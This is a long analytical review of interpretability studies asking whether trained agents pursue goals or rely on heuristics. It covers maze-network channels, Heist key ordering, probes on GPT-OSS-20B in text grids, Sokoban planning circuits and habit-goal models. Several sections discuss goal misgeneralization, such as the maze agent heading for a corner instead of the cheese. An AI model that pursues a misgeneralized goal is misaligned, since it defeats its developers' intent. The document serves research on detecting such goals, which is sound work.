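A study of this network's last convolutional layer led to the idea that the network adds up many components, each favouring one direction. The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and looked for the channels whose activations differed most between them. Channel 121 had high activations when the path led up, and channel 73 had high activations when it led right.

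The study then examined decision squares where channel 73 was high. With the cheese in the region used for training, the cheese lay to the right and the mouse went right in 98% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but the path to the right led to the cheese in only a third of these and to the top-right corner in the rest. The last layers therefore responded to the channel as they had in training, but the channel no longer reliably indicated where the cheese was. This narrows the search for the fault to the layers that feed the channel.

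Switching off channel 121, to test whether it causes the upward moves, raised the mouse's success rate from about 40% to 52% in the mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse up, but weaker evidence that the misgeneralization is located there. The path to the cheese seldom leads up in these mazes, so weakening any upward push would help.

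Both a collection of rules and a planner would produce channels like these, because a planner also has to choose a direction for its next step. Telling them apart requires knowing whether earlier layers compute that direction from a route, which the study does not establish.

### An agent with four targets

A master's thesis extended the work to Heist, a maze game in which an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then takes a gem. When the researcher placed different objects at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded at different levels, rather than separate channels responding to each object as the maze network might have suggested. Over the walk along the corridor, the channels' patterns for different objects correlated at 0.93 or more in the last two convolutional layers.

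In a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer sent it to the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The thesis attributes this to a pattern in the channels, where strongly negative values mark the areas the agent still has to visit and fade as it collects each object. So raising all the values imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone.

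The fixed order looks more like a learned sequence than a plan for getting the gem. Still, an agent that wanted the gem and wrongly believed it always needed the keys would behave the same way.

Editing activations can put a network in a state it never enters by itself, where it may compute differently. When the researcher set single channels to chosen values, most of the successful edits needed values beyond the highest 0.1% that occur in normal play, so they are weak evidence about how the agent normally picks a target. Setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, a value within the normal range, made the agent go to the fourth arm every time. This is better evidence that the negative values guide the agent. Resampling also lowers the risk, because the copied values come from real runs, but their combination with the network's other activations may still be new.

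### Maps and plans in a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to GPT-OSS-20B while it navigated the text grids. The researchers took activations from three layers, first at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and again at the end of its reasoning, just before it chose a move. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted from the activations whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

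A probe with one hidden layer classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% at best, on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, classified 39.1% correctly on those grids. The model thus seems to encode the grid in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The first probe found 83% to 99% of goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal and identified walls poorly. Its single best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was on average less than two squares off, even in the largest grids.

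The accuracy of these maps fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterward, while information about its next move became clearer. To measure that information, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that the decoder could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses.

| Moves predicted correctly from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
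|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The paper concludes that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid toward the immediate choice. The evidence for a longer plan is weak. The decoder gets five moves right in 7.3% of cases, which is far above random guessing, but routes tend to run straight and rarely double back, so a decoder that had learned only this would also do far better than random guessing. A fairer baseline would be the same decoder without the activations.

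The researchers also tested whether the model's mistakes make sense given its own map. They worked out the best moves on the decoded grid, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, so they aren't evidence that the model lacks a goal.

The argument needs a further control. In the largest grids, the published figures imply that about 83% of the model's correct moves and 60% of its mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. If the model simply acted on this map, the two rates should be about equal. Some mistakes will also look optimal on any inaccurate map by chance, particularly in open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good. To test for this, the researchers could shift the agent and the goal on each map by the same distance in a random direction and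 score the mistakes again. If nearly as many mistakes were optimal on the shifted maps, the 57.9% would be weak evidence that the model acts on the decoded map.

Editing the model had mixed results. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid, then transplanted activations from one version to the other. Transplants at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but transplants at all layers together always did if made on the text of the grid or just before the answer. The second result is less informative than it looks, because replacing everything the model has computed about the text of a grid amounts to giving it the other grid to read, and replacing everything just before the answer comes close to copying the answer. The probes show that information about the goal is present, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it in the form the probes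 recovered. The paper leaves this causal link as an open challenge.

### Learned planning in Sokoban

The best internal evidence for planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind found that a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning played the game very well and improved when given extra time before its first move. The network keeps a memory laid out like the board and updates it three times before each move. Its behaviour looked like planning, but a large set of heuristics could also have produced it.

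In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes on the network's memory did far better than probes on the board itself. The comparison was needed because a probe given enough information might learn to solve part of the puzzle on its own.

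Together, the predictions for all squares form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues observed these routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, with some changing after they ran into an obstacle. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each update. The agent also adapted its routes in levels where walls appeared or vanished, which had not happened in training.

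Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the first square of the long one. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
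| The agent's own path | From the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | From the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to the next. The agent has only two sensible routes, so a disturbance that keeps it off one may be enough to send it down the other. The probe vectors still did much better in every comparison.

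In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested the same type of network on hard levels. They changed a probe's prediction for one square and recorded how often the agent's next action changed to match. The second column below gives the probe's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe. The last column counts an edit as successful if the researchers could make the agent take at least one alternative direction.

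| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network contains fairly accurate information about which box comes next, yet changing that information hardly affects what the agent does. A probe can therefore detect information that has little influence on the agent's choice, perhaps because it is a by-product of something else. But an edit may also fail because it was clumsy. In 2025, some of the same researchers read the agent's direction from individual channels instead of using a probe, and edits to those channels worked 53.2% of the time.

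That later work, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, comes closest to explaining how the plan arises. Of the 96 channels in the network's memory, 59 hold parts of routes. A high value in a "down" channel at some square means that a box on that square will be pushed down later. The network's weights copy such values from square to square:

- Starting values appear next to boxes and targets, in the direction a box could move.
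- Some weights extend a route by one square along its direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker weights let it turn, so routes go straight where they can.
- Walls produce negative values. These travel back along the route and erase its last steps, which gives another route room to grow.
- Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

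The copying weights contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a box ends up when the agent pushes it. To test how much the network relies on the stored routes, the researchers erased the memory of the 59 route channels at each step, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. When the researchers multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They would have been unlikely to find that change if they had misunderstood what these weights do.

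It is less clear whether the network also searches, meaning that it compares several complete plans by their predicted value. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a value attached to each plan and found none, though they had low confidence that there is no search. Bush and colleagues saw signs of evaluation when routes changed after meeting an obstacle. The competition between stronger and weaker routes would explain both findings, because it lets one plan replace another without the network computing a score for each.

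This network fits the goal-based account well because it represents where the boxes should end up, works out which pushes would bring them there, and changes its actions to match when either of these changes. The evidence comes mainly from one game and one architecture, whose board-shaped memory and repeated updates suit this kind of planning. Four other networks trained from different random seeds gave similar results, and Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and a second architecture. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

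### A bag of heuristics

Other networks reach correct answers without anything like this. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of language models that do simple arithmetic. They found a sparse set of neurons, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as an operand falling within some range, and raises the score of certain answers. They call this unordered combination of rules a "bag of heuristics" and found that it explains most of the models' accuracy.

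A network can get the right answer by combining heuristics. Suppose that, for 47 + 38, one rule favours answers between 80 and 90 and another favours answers that end in 5. Neither rule computes the sum, but only 85 satisfies both.

Arithmetic gives a system no outcome to pursue, so the result is not evidence against goals in agents. It does show what a system that relies on heuristics looks like inside, and it suggests a prediction to test in agents. Removing one rule from such a system should hurt performance only in cases that match the rule's pattern, while removing a route-finder should hurt it wherever the route is not obvious.

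A single model can contain both goals and heuristics. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. One path estimates the approximate size of the answer while another works out its last digit. The model also chose a rhyme word before writing the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme. We therefore can't infer much about how a model handles one task from finding heuristics in another.

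### When the search finds nothing

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at pictures of the activations in one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. In the first layer they found channels for walls, paths and corners. In a later layer they found channels that respond near the mouse, but none that respond only to the cheese. They suggested that the network might ignore the cheese because it had learned the wrong goal, or that the pictures were too coarse to show a response to the cheese.

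Mini and colleagues had found 11 channels that track the cheese in a network from the same set. A reader who saw only Trim and Grayston's result could have concluded that the network does not represent the cheese. That result may have depended on which layer they inspected, and they mentioned deeper layers as a possible place to look.

The other studies show more ways to miss a goal. The linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B missed much of the map that a slightly larger probe recovered. In Heist, a search for a gem channel would have failed because the objects share channels and differ in activation level. In the maze network, the 11 channels found did not account for all of the cheese-tracking. A goal may also exist only in how the weights turn positions into moves, with no activation that represents it.

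A negative result is more convincing if the same method succeeds on a network known to respond to the goal. The maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with cheese regions of different sizes allow this comparison. If a method clearly detects the cheese in the network trained with the largest region but finds no trace of it in the network trained with a single corner square, the absence is probably real. If it detects the cheese in neither network, the method is too weak to settle the question.

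## Two kinds of system or a matter of degree

The Sokoban network plans routes for its boxes before pushing them, which fits the goal-based account well. The neurons that do arithmetic in a language model each push the output toward certain answers and together produce the right one, which fits the heuristic account well. Most agents that people disagree about fit neither account as well, so a tester has to decide whether to classify them as one or the other, or place them somewhere in between.

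### The case for a divide

People who see two kinds of system distinguish those that choose actions by estimating their consequences from those that do not. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* points out that a system that only stores average rewards cannot adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences.

The difference between the two kinds of system grows as situations become less like those in training. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach an office in a building with 20 doors. In training, at most two doors are locked at a time, which allows 211 combinations. A robot with a stored route for each combination does as well in training as one that works out a route from the floor plan. With ten doors locked, there are 184,756 combinations, and the first robot has no stored route for any of them, while the second needs only a little more time to work one out.

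The example makes the divide look sharp because the first robot's rules are so specific. Blocking off dead ends involves no planning, yet it solves any maze without loops, however large. A tester who tried a robot using this procedure on ever larger loop-free mazes would never see it fail and might conclude that it plans. A maze with loops would show that it doesn't, because the procedure leaves several routes open and cannot pick the shortest. Very unfamiliar tests therefore distinguish the two accounts only if they break the regularity that the rules depend on, and the tester may not know what it is.

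### Planning that stops partway

The case for degrees begins with the fact that planners rely on stored values too. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, describe a common design in artificial systems. The system simulates the future up to some depth, then uses habitual values in place of whatever lies beyond. For a depth of d steps, and without discounting, the estimated value of an action is

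$$Q_d = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_d + V(s_d)$$

where the r's are the rewards in the simulated steps and V(s_d) is the stored value of the place where the simulation stops. At a depth of zero, only the stored value of the action itself remains.

For example, in the building with money in its rooms, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which used to contain $10. The other route, through room 2, is worth $50. The learner then visits only room 5 and finds $100 there.

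| Depth of planning from the lobby | Estimated value of room 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 steps | 10 | Room 2 |
| 3 steps | 100 | Room 1 (correct) |

Planning depth varies by degree, but the response to this particular change is all-or-nothing and switches between a depth of two steps and a depth of three. A single devaluation test can therefore give a clear yes or no even when a system's planning varies by degree.

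Keramati and colleagues found that people used this mixed strategy in a three-step task, and that time pressure made them plan fewer steps ahead. A person's position on the scale therefore depends partly on the circumstances.

Planning and habit can also be nested within each other. A plan can include ready-made action sequences, which Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) treat as habits in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) considers the reverse, in which habit selects the goal and planning works out how to reach it. Someone who goes for coffee at ten every morning out of habit may still plan a way around a closed corridor.

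A single network can also produce both kinds of behaviour. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, trained a simulated robot whose movements depend on a pair of numbers they call its intention. In habitual mode, the robot draws these numbers at random from a fixed distribution that contains no information about any goal. In goal-directed mode, it adjusts them until its prediction of what it will see matches the goal. The same policy network turns the numbers into movements in both modes, and the robot needs no extra training to switch.

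Someone who believes in a divide can accept all of this. Han and colleagues' robot either searches for a suitable intention or doesn't, and a planner of depth three either reaches room 5 in its simulation or doesn't. On this view the divide is between kinds of decision, and whether a whole system pursues goals is a matter of degree because it makes many decisions in different ways.

### Goals that a context switches on

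Shard theory is a middle position. It describes context-activated influences, called shards, which can be as simple as a reflex or can involve finding a route to an outcome. The system as a whole need not have one goal, and an observer may find different goals in different contexts.

Mini and colleagues use this language for the maze network. In one of their mazes, the mouse came within three squares of the cheese and still went to the corner. The team had expected two goals, the cheese and the corner, and at first dismissed mazes that fit neither as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the network's goals are richer than those two.

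If shard theory is right, forecasting a system's behavior takes two steps. The tester has to work out which pursuit the cues in a new situation will trigger, and then how the system will carry out that pursuit, which may depend on planning. The goal-based account requires only the second step, and the heuristic account requires only a version of the first.

An observer can also fit the theory to any record of behaviour by adding a shard for every exception, as with a utility function over whole histories. The theory gets its content from its claim about where shards come from. Shards should become active in situations that resemble those in which reward reinforced them, so the training history should predict their triggers. Turner's prediction about straight-line distance was a test of this kind, although the evidence for that effect is weak. A stricter test would fix the number of shards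 and their triggers on one set of mazes, then check whether they predict behaviour in new mazes better than a single goal with the same number of adjustable parameters.

### Habit and intention in the same keypress

Experiments with people and animals support the idea that goals and habits can both influence an action. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, the most influential view of how actions become habits is that, with practice, the habit's influence grows until it exceeds the goal's. On that view, both would be present for a long stretch of training.

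*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich et al., 2026) measured both kinds of control in the same trials. Sixty people pressed one of four keys to match a target on the screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half of the blocks, the targets repeated a sequence of twelve positions, mostly without the participants noticing. In 15% of trials, two targets appeared and the participants chose between them. One was rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%. The sequence sometimes led to the better key and sometimes to the worse one.

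The simplest of their models with a habit in it gives the probability of choosing the better key as

$$p = \sigma(\theta_Q\,\Delta Q + \theta_R\,\Delta R)$$

Here ΔQ is the difference in learned reward between the two keys, ΔR is the difference in how often the participant has pressed each one after the same two preceding keys, and the θ's are weights. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. With invented weights of 5 for reward and 1 for repetition, and a reward difference of 0.6, a participant chooses the better key 95% of the time when there is no sequence, 98% when the sequence agrees with the goal and 88% when it conflicts.

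A more flexible model fit the data better. Participants suppressed the habit when it conflicted with their aim and relied on it when the two agreed, so the weight on habit changed with the context. A fixed position on a scale between habit and goal would not describe these people well, even within one session.

The study's vocabulary also complicates the idea of a single scale. Its "goal-directed" component stores a running average of the reward for each key, which researchers who use the two-step task would call habitual. Its "habit" component repeats past choices regardless of reward. The results show that people combine an instructed aim with repetition, but not how they combine either of these with looking ahead.

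### Two networks and one trade-off

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, argue that a brain would have both kinds of control because an agent benefits from describing its own behaviour briefly. A short description captures what its past tasks had in common, which helps with new ones.

Their agent consists of two recurrent networks with the same structure and the same inputs. The default network proposes a probability for each action. The control network can override the proposal, and it determines what the agent does. Training maximises

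$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)]$$

where R is the total reward, π the policy of the control network and π₀ that of the default network. L(π₀) is the length of a description of the default policy, which training keeps short by adding noise to the default network. L(π|π₀) is the extra information needed to describe the control policy to someone who already knows the default. If the default network gives "left" a probability of 90% and the control network gives "right" 90%, the extra cost is about 2.5 bits for that choice. If they agree, it is zero. The weight λ sets how much brevity counts against reward.

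In one task, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. The complete agent followed the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent place, because the default network had learned to ignore the cue. They compare the agent to patients with prefrontal cortex damage, who tend to end up at familiar destinations when told to go somewhere else.

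After the removal, the system still navigated to a place. An observer who had never seen the cue affect its behaviour could have thought it had one fixed goal. The same behaviour is therefore habitual by one standard, because it does not respond to the current instruction, and goal-seeking by another.

Habits also strengthened with practice. When a reward stopped depending on an action, agents that had trained longer took longer to stop taking that action, and removing the default network weakened this effect. In another task, the agent chose between options with several features. When the researchers lowered the penalty for disagreement between the networks, the agent weighed all the features, but the default network still relied on one, so the system kept a heuristic that the agent's choices no longer revealed.

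In a version of the two-step task, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the control network showed a planner's pattern and the default network a simple learner's pattern only at carefully chosen settings. Across much of the range they explored, the patterns were mixed, and either could appear in either network.

The simulation supports the case for degrees, but less strongly than it may seem. Moskovitz and colleagues built the agent as two networks, so they did not show that the trade-off would split an agent built as one. The planner's pattern is also weak evidence of planning. The task signalled changes in where each option led, but a learner could handle those changes with eight reward-as-cue rules instead of four.

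### Why one scale is too few

A system can have a single scale from habitual to goal-directed control if its designers build one in. The language-model agent in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* scores each action by a weighted sum of its value for the goal and the strength of the habit behind it. If the agent's standing preference for goal-directed control is 0.8 and stress halves it, the goal gets a weight of 0.4 and the habit 0.6. The goal's weight is then enough to place the agent on the scale at any moment.

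Trained networks don't come with such a number, and a system can have some of the properties that people associate with goals while lacking others. Anyone can change a thermostat's target by turning a single dial, but the thermostat doesn't plan ahead. The learner with stored predictions responds to a new value in room 5 but not to a new route. A navigation program plans hundreds of turns ahead but can do nothing except drive. Ranking these systems from "heuristic" to "goal-based" requires deciding which property matters most, which depends on what one wants to predict, so four separate measurements would be more informative than a single ranking.

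Systems can differ in how wide a range of contexts one goal explains. To measure this range, a tester fits a goal to the system's choices in some situations, then counts how many choices the goal and a rule based on cues each predict correctly in others. She widens the set of situations until the goal no longer does better than the rule. The goal has to be an outcome in the world, not the system's own actions.

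**Response to value** measures how much behaviour changes when the outcome's value changes. It uses the devaluation test, comparing a devalued copy of the system with a control copy. If the control copy goes to the nut in 80% of distant mazes and the devalued copy in 20%, the score is (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75. A system that gives up the outcome completely scores 1, and one that carries on as before scores 0.

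**Depth** is how many steps ahead the system computes. To measure it, a tester changes something one step away from the choice, then two steps away, and so on, and records the greatest distance at which the change still affects the choice. This distance is a lower limit if a longer route also makes the task harder in other ways. Decoding future moves from the system's activations adds evidence if editing those activations changes what the system does.

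To test whether the information about a goal sits in one place that can be redirected, a tester can edit one stored quantity and compare how often the system competently pursues the new target with how often it does so after random edits of the same size. The tester also needs edits that should change nothing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* included such a control for its transplants. When a transplant left the best move unchanged, the model's move also stayed the same in all 144 cases, so the transplants were not simply disrupting the model.

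All four scores depend on the tester's choice of goal, situations and baseline, so Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that no such measure is objective applies to them too. Reporting the scores separately at least shows which choices affected each one.

### Three agents on four dimensions

The table below profiles the three agents that researchers have studied most closely for this question. An empty cell means that the experiments on that agent did not measure that property.

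| Agent | Range | Response to value | Depth | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the end | Wide: "get to the right-hand end" fits most levels with a moved coin | | | |
| Maze network, trained with the cheese in a 5 by 5 region | Moderate: neither the cheese nor the corner fits all mazes | | | Partial: one activation can redirect it, mostly toward the upper right |
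| GPT-OSS-20B agent in text grids | Wide within grids: four changes of layout made no clear difference, but a useless key sometimes diverted it | Indirect: took the key in every run that required it, and in 17% of runs where it opened nothing | At least one move, with weak evidence for five | Not in any one tested layer: only edits to all layers changed its move |

The first row shows why range is not enough. The CoinRun agent does well on it, but so would a reflex for running right.

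The third row is the fullest, but two of its entries need care. Removing the door made the key worthless and also changed the picture the model saw, and nobody changed the value of the goal square itself. On depth, a probe could estimate the remaining distance to the goal with an average error of about three steps, and the lengths of the decoded plans had a median error of one step. Estimating distance is useful for planning, but a system could do it without having a route to the goal.

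The maze network's partial redirection also suggests that finding a route is at least partly separate from knowing the target. Mini and colleagues point out that the network could have used the cheese to work out where the top right was. In that case, making one channel indicate one position while the others indicated another might have ruined its navigation. Instead, in many mazes the mouse walked competently to the new place. The channels are not all interchangeable, however. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze.

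### Do the dimensions move together?

A single scale would be a good summary if systems that scored higher on one dimension usually scored higher on the others. Only seven of the table's twelve cells have an entry, and range is the only dimension with an entry for every agent. The maze network and the GPT-OSS-20B agent can be compared on two dimensions, and each scores higher on one. A single goal explains the language model's behaviour over a wider range, but a single edit redirects the maze network more easily.

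That reversal is weak evidence against a single scale, because the two networks have very different architectures, and a channel laid out like a map is easier to edit than information spread over a language model's layers. An experimenter can also redirect the language model completely by changing the text of the grid. In favor of a single scale, Gillan and colleagues found that people who planned more in the two-step task also responded more to devaluation. The Sokoban network also scores well on at least three dimensions, since it adapts to changed levels, stores routes several pushes long and often follows edited routes.

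A proper test needs many networks and all four scores for each. The family of maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained with different cheese regions would be a good start. If one underlying property produces all the correlations between the scores, the correlations have to satisfy

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second dimension, and so on. Correlations of 0.72, 0.42, 0.63, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.56, in the order of the formula, pass, since every product is 0.30. If the first two rose to 0.9 and 0.8 while the rest stayed the same, the first product would be 0.72, and a single scale would misrepresent the networks.

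Chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.25 with 16 networks, which is too much for this test, and by about 0.1 with 100. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents with little compute, but in mazes where an object was about four steps away, so depth could hardly vary. The tester would also have to compare networks of similar skill, because longer training could raise all four scores and make them look like one scale.

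### When a yes or no still helps

Decisions often require a yes-or-no answer even when the underlying property is a matter of degree. For example, a developer may want to know whether a system's past behaviour justifies a forecast about a new situation. She can make one forecast on each account. If the forecasts agree, she doesn't have to choose between the accounts for this decision, though both forecasts could still be wrong. If they disagree, she needs to know whether the system's choice responds to this change at this distance. That is a yes-or-no question, like whether the learner in the lobby responds to the new money in room 5.

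How sure she has to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If acting on a wrong forecast would do ten times as much harm as holding the system back unnecessarily, she should act only if she is more than about 91% confident (10/11) in the forecast. A test result can give her that confidence only for changes of the kind tested. If a mouse gives up a devalued nut three steps away, that doesn't show that it would do so from thirty steps away, or that it would respond to a new route. For a system like the maze network, she also has to consider which pursuit the new situation will trigger, and tests in mazes with the cheese near the corner are weak evidence about mazes where it is far away.
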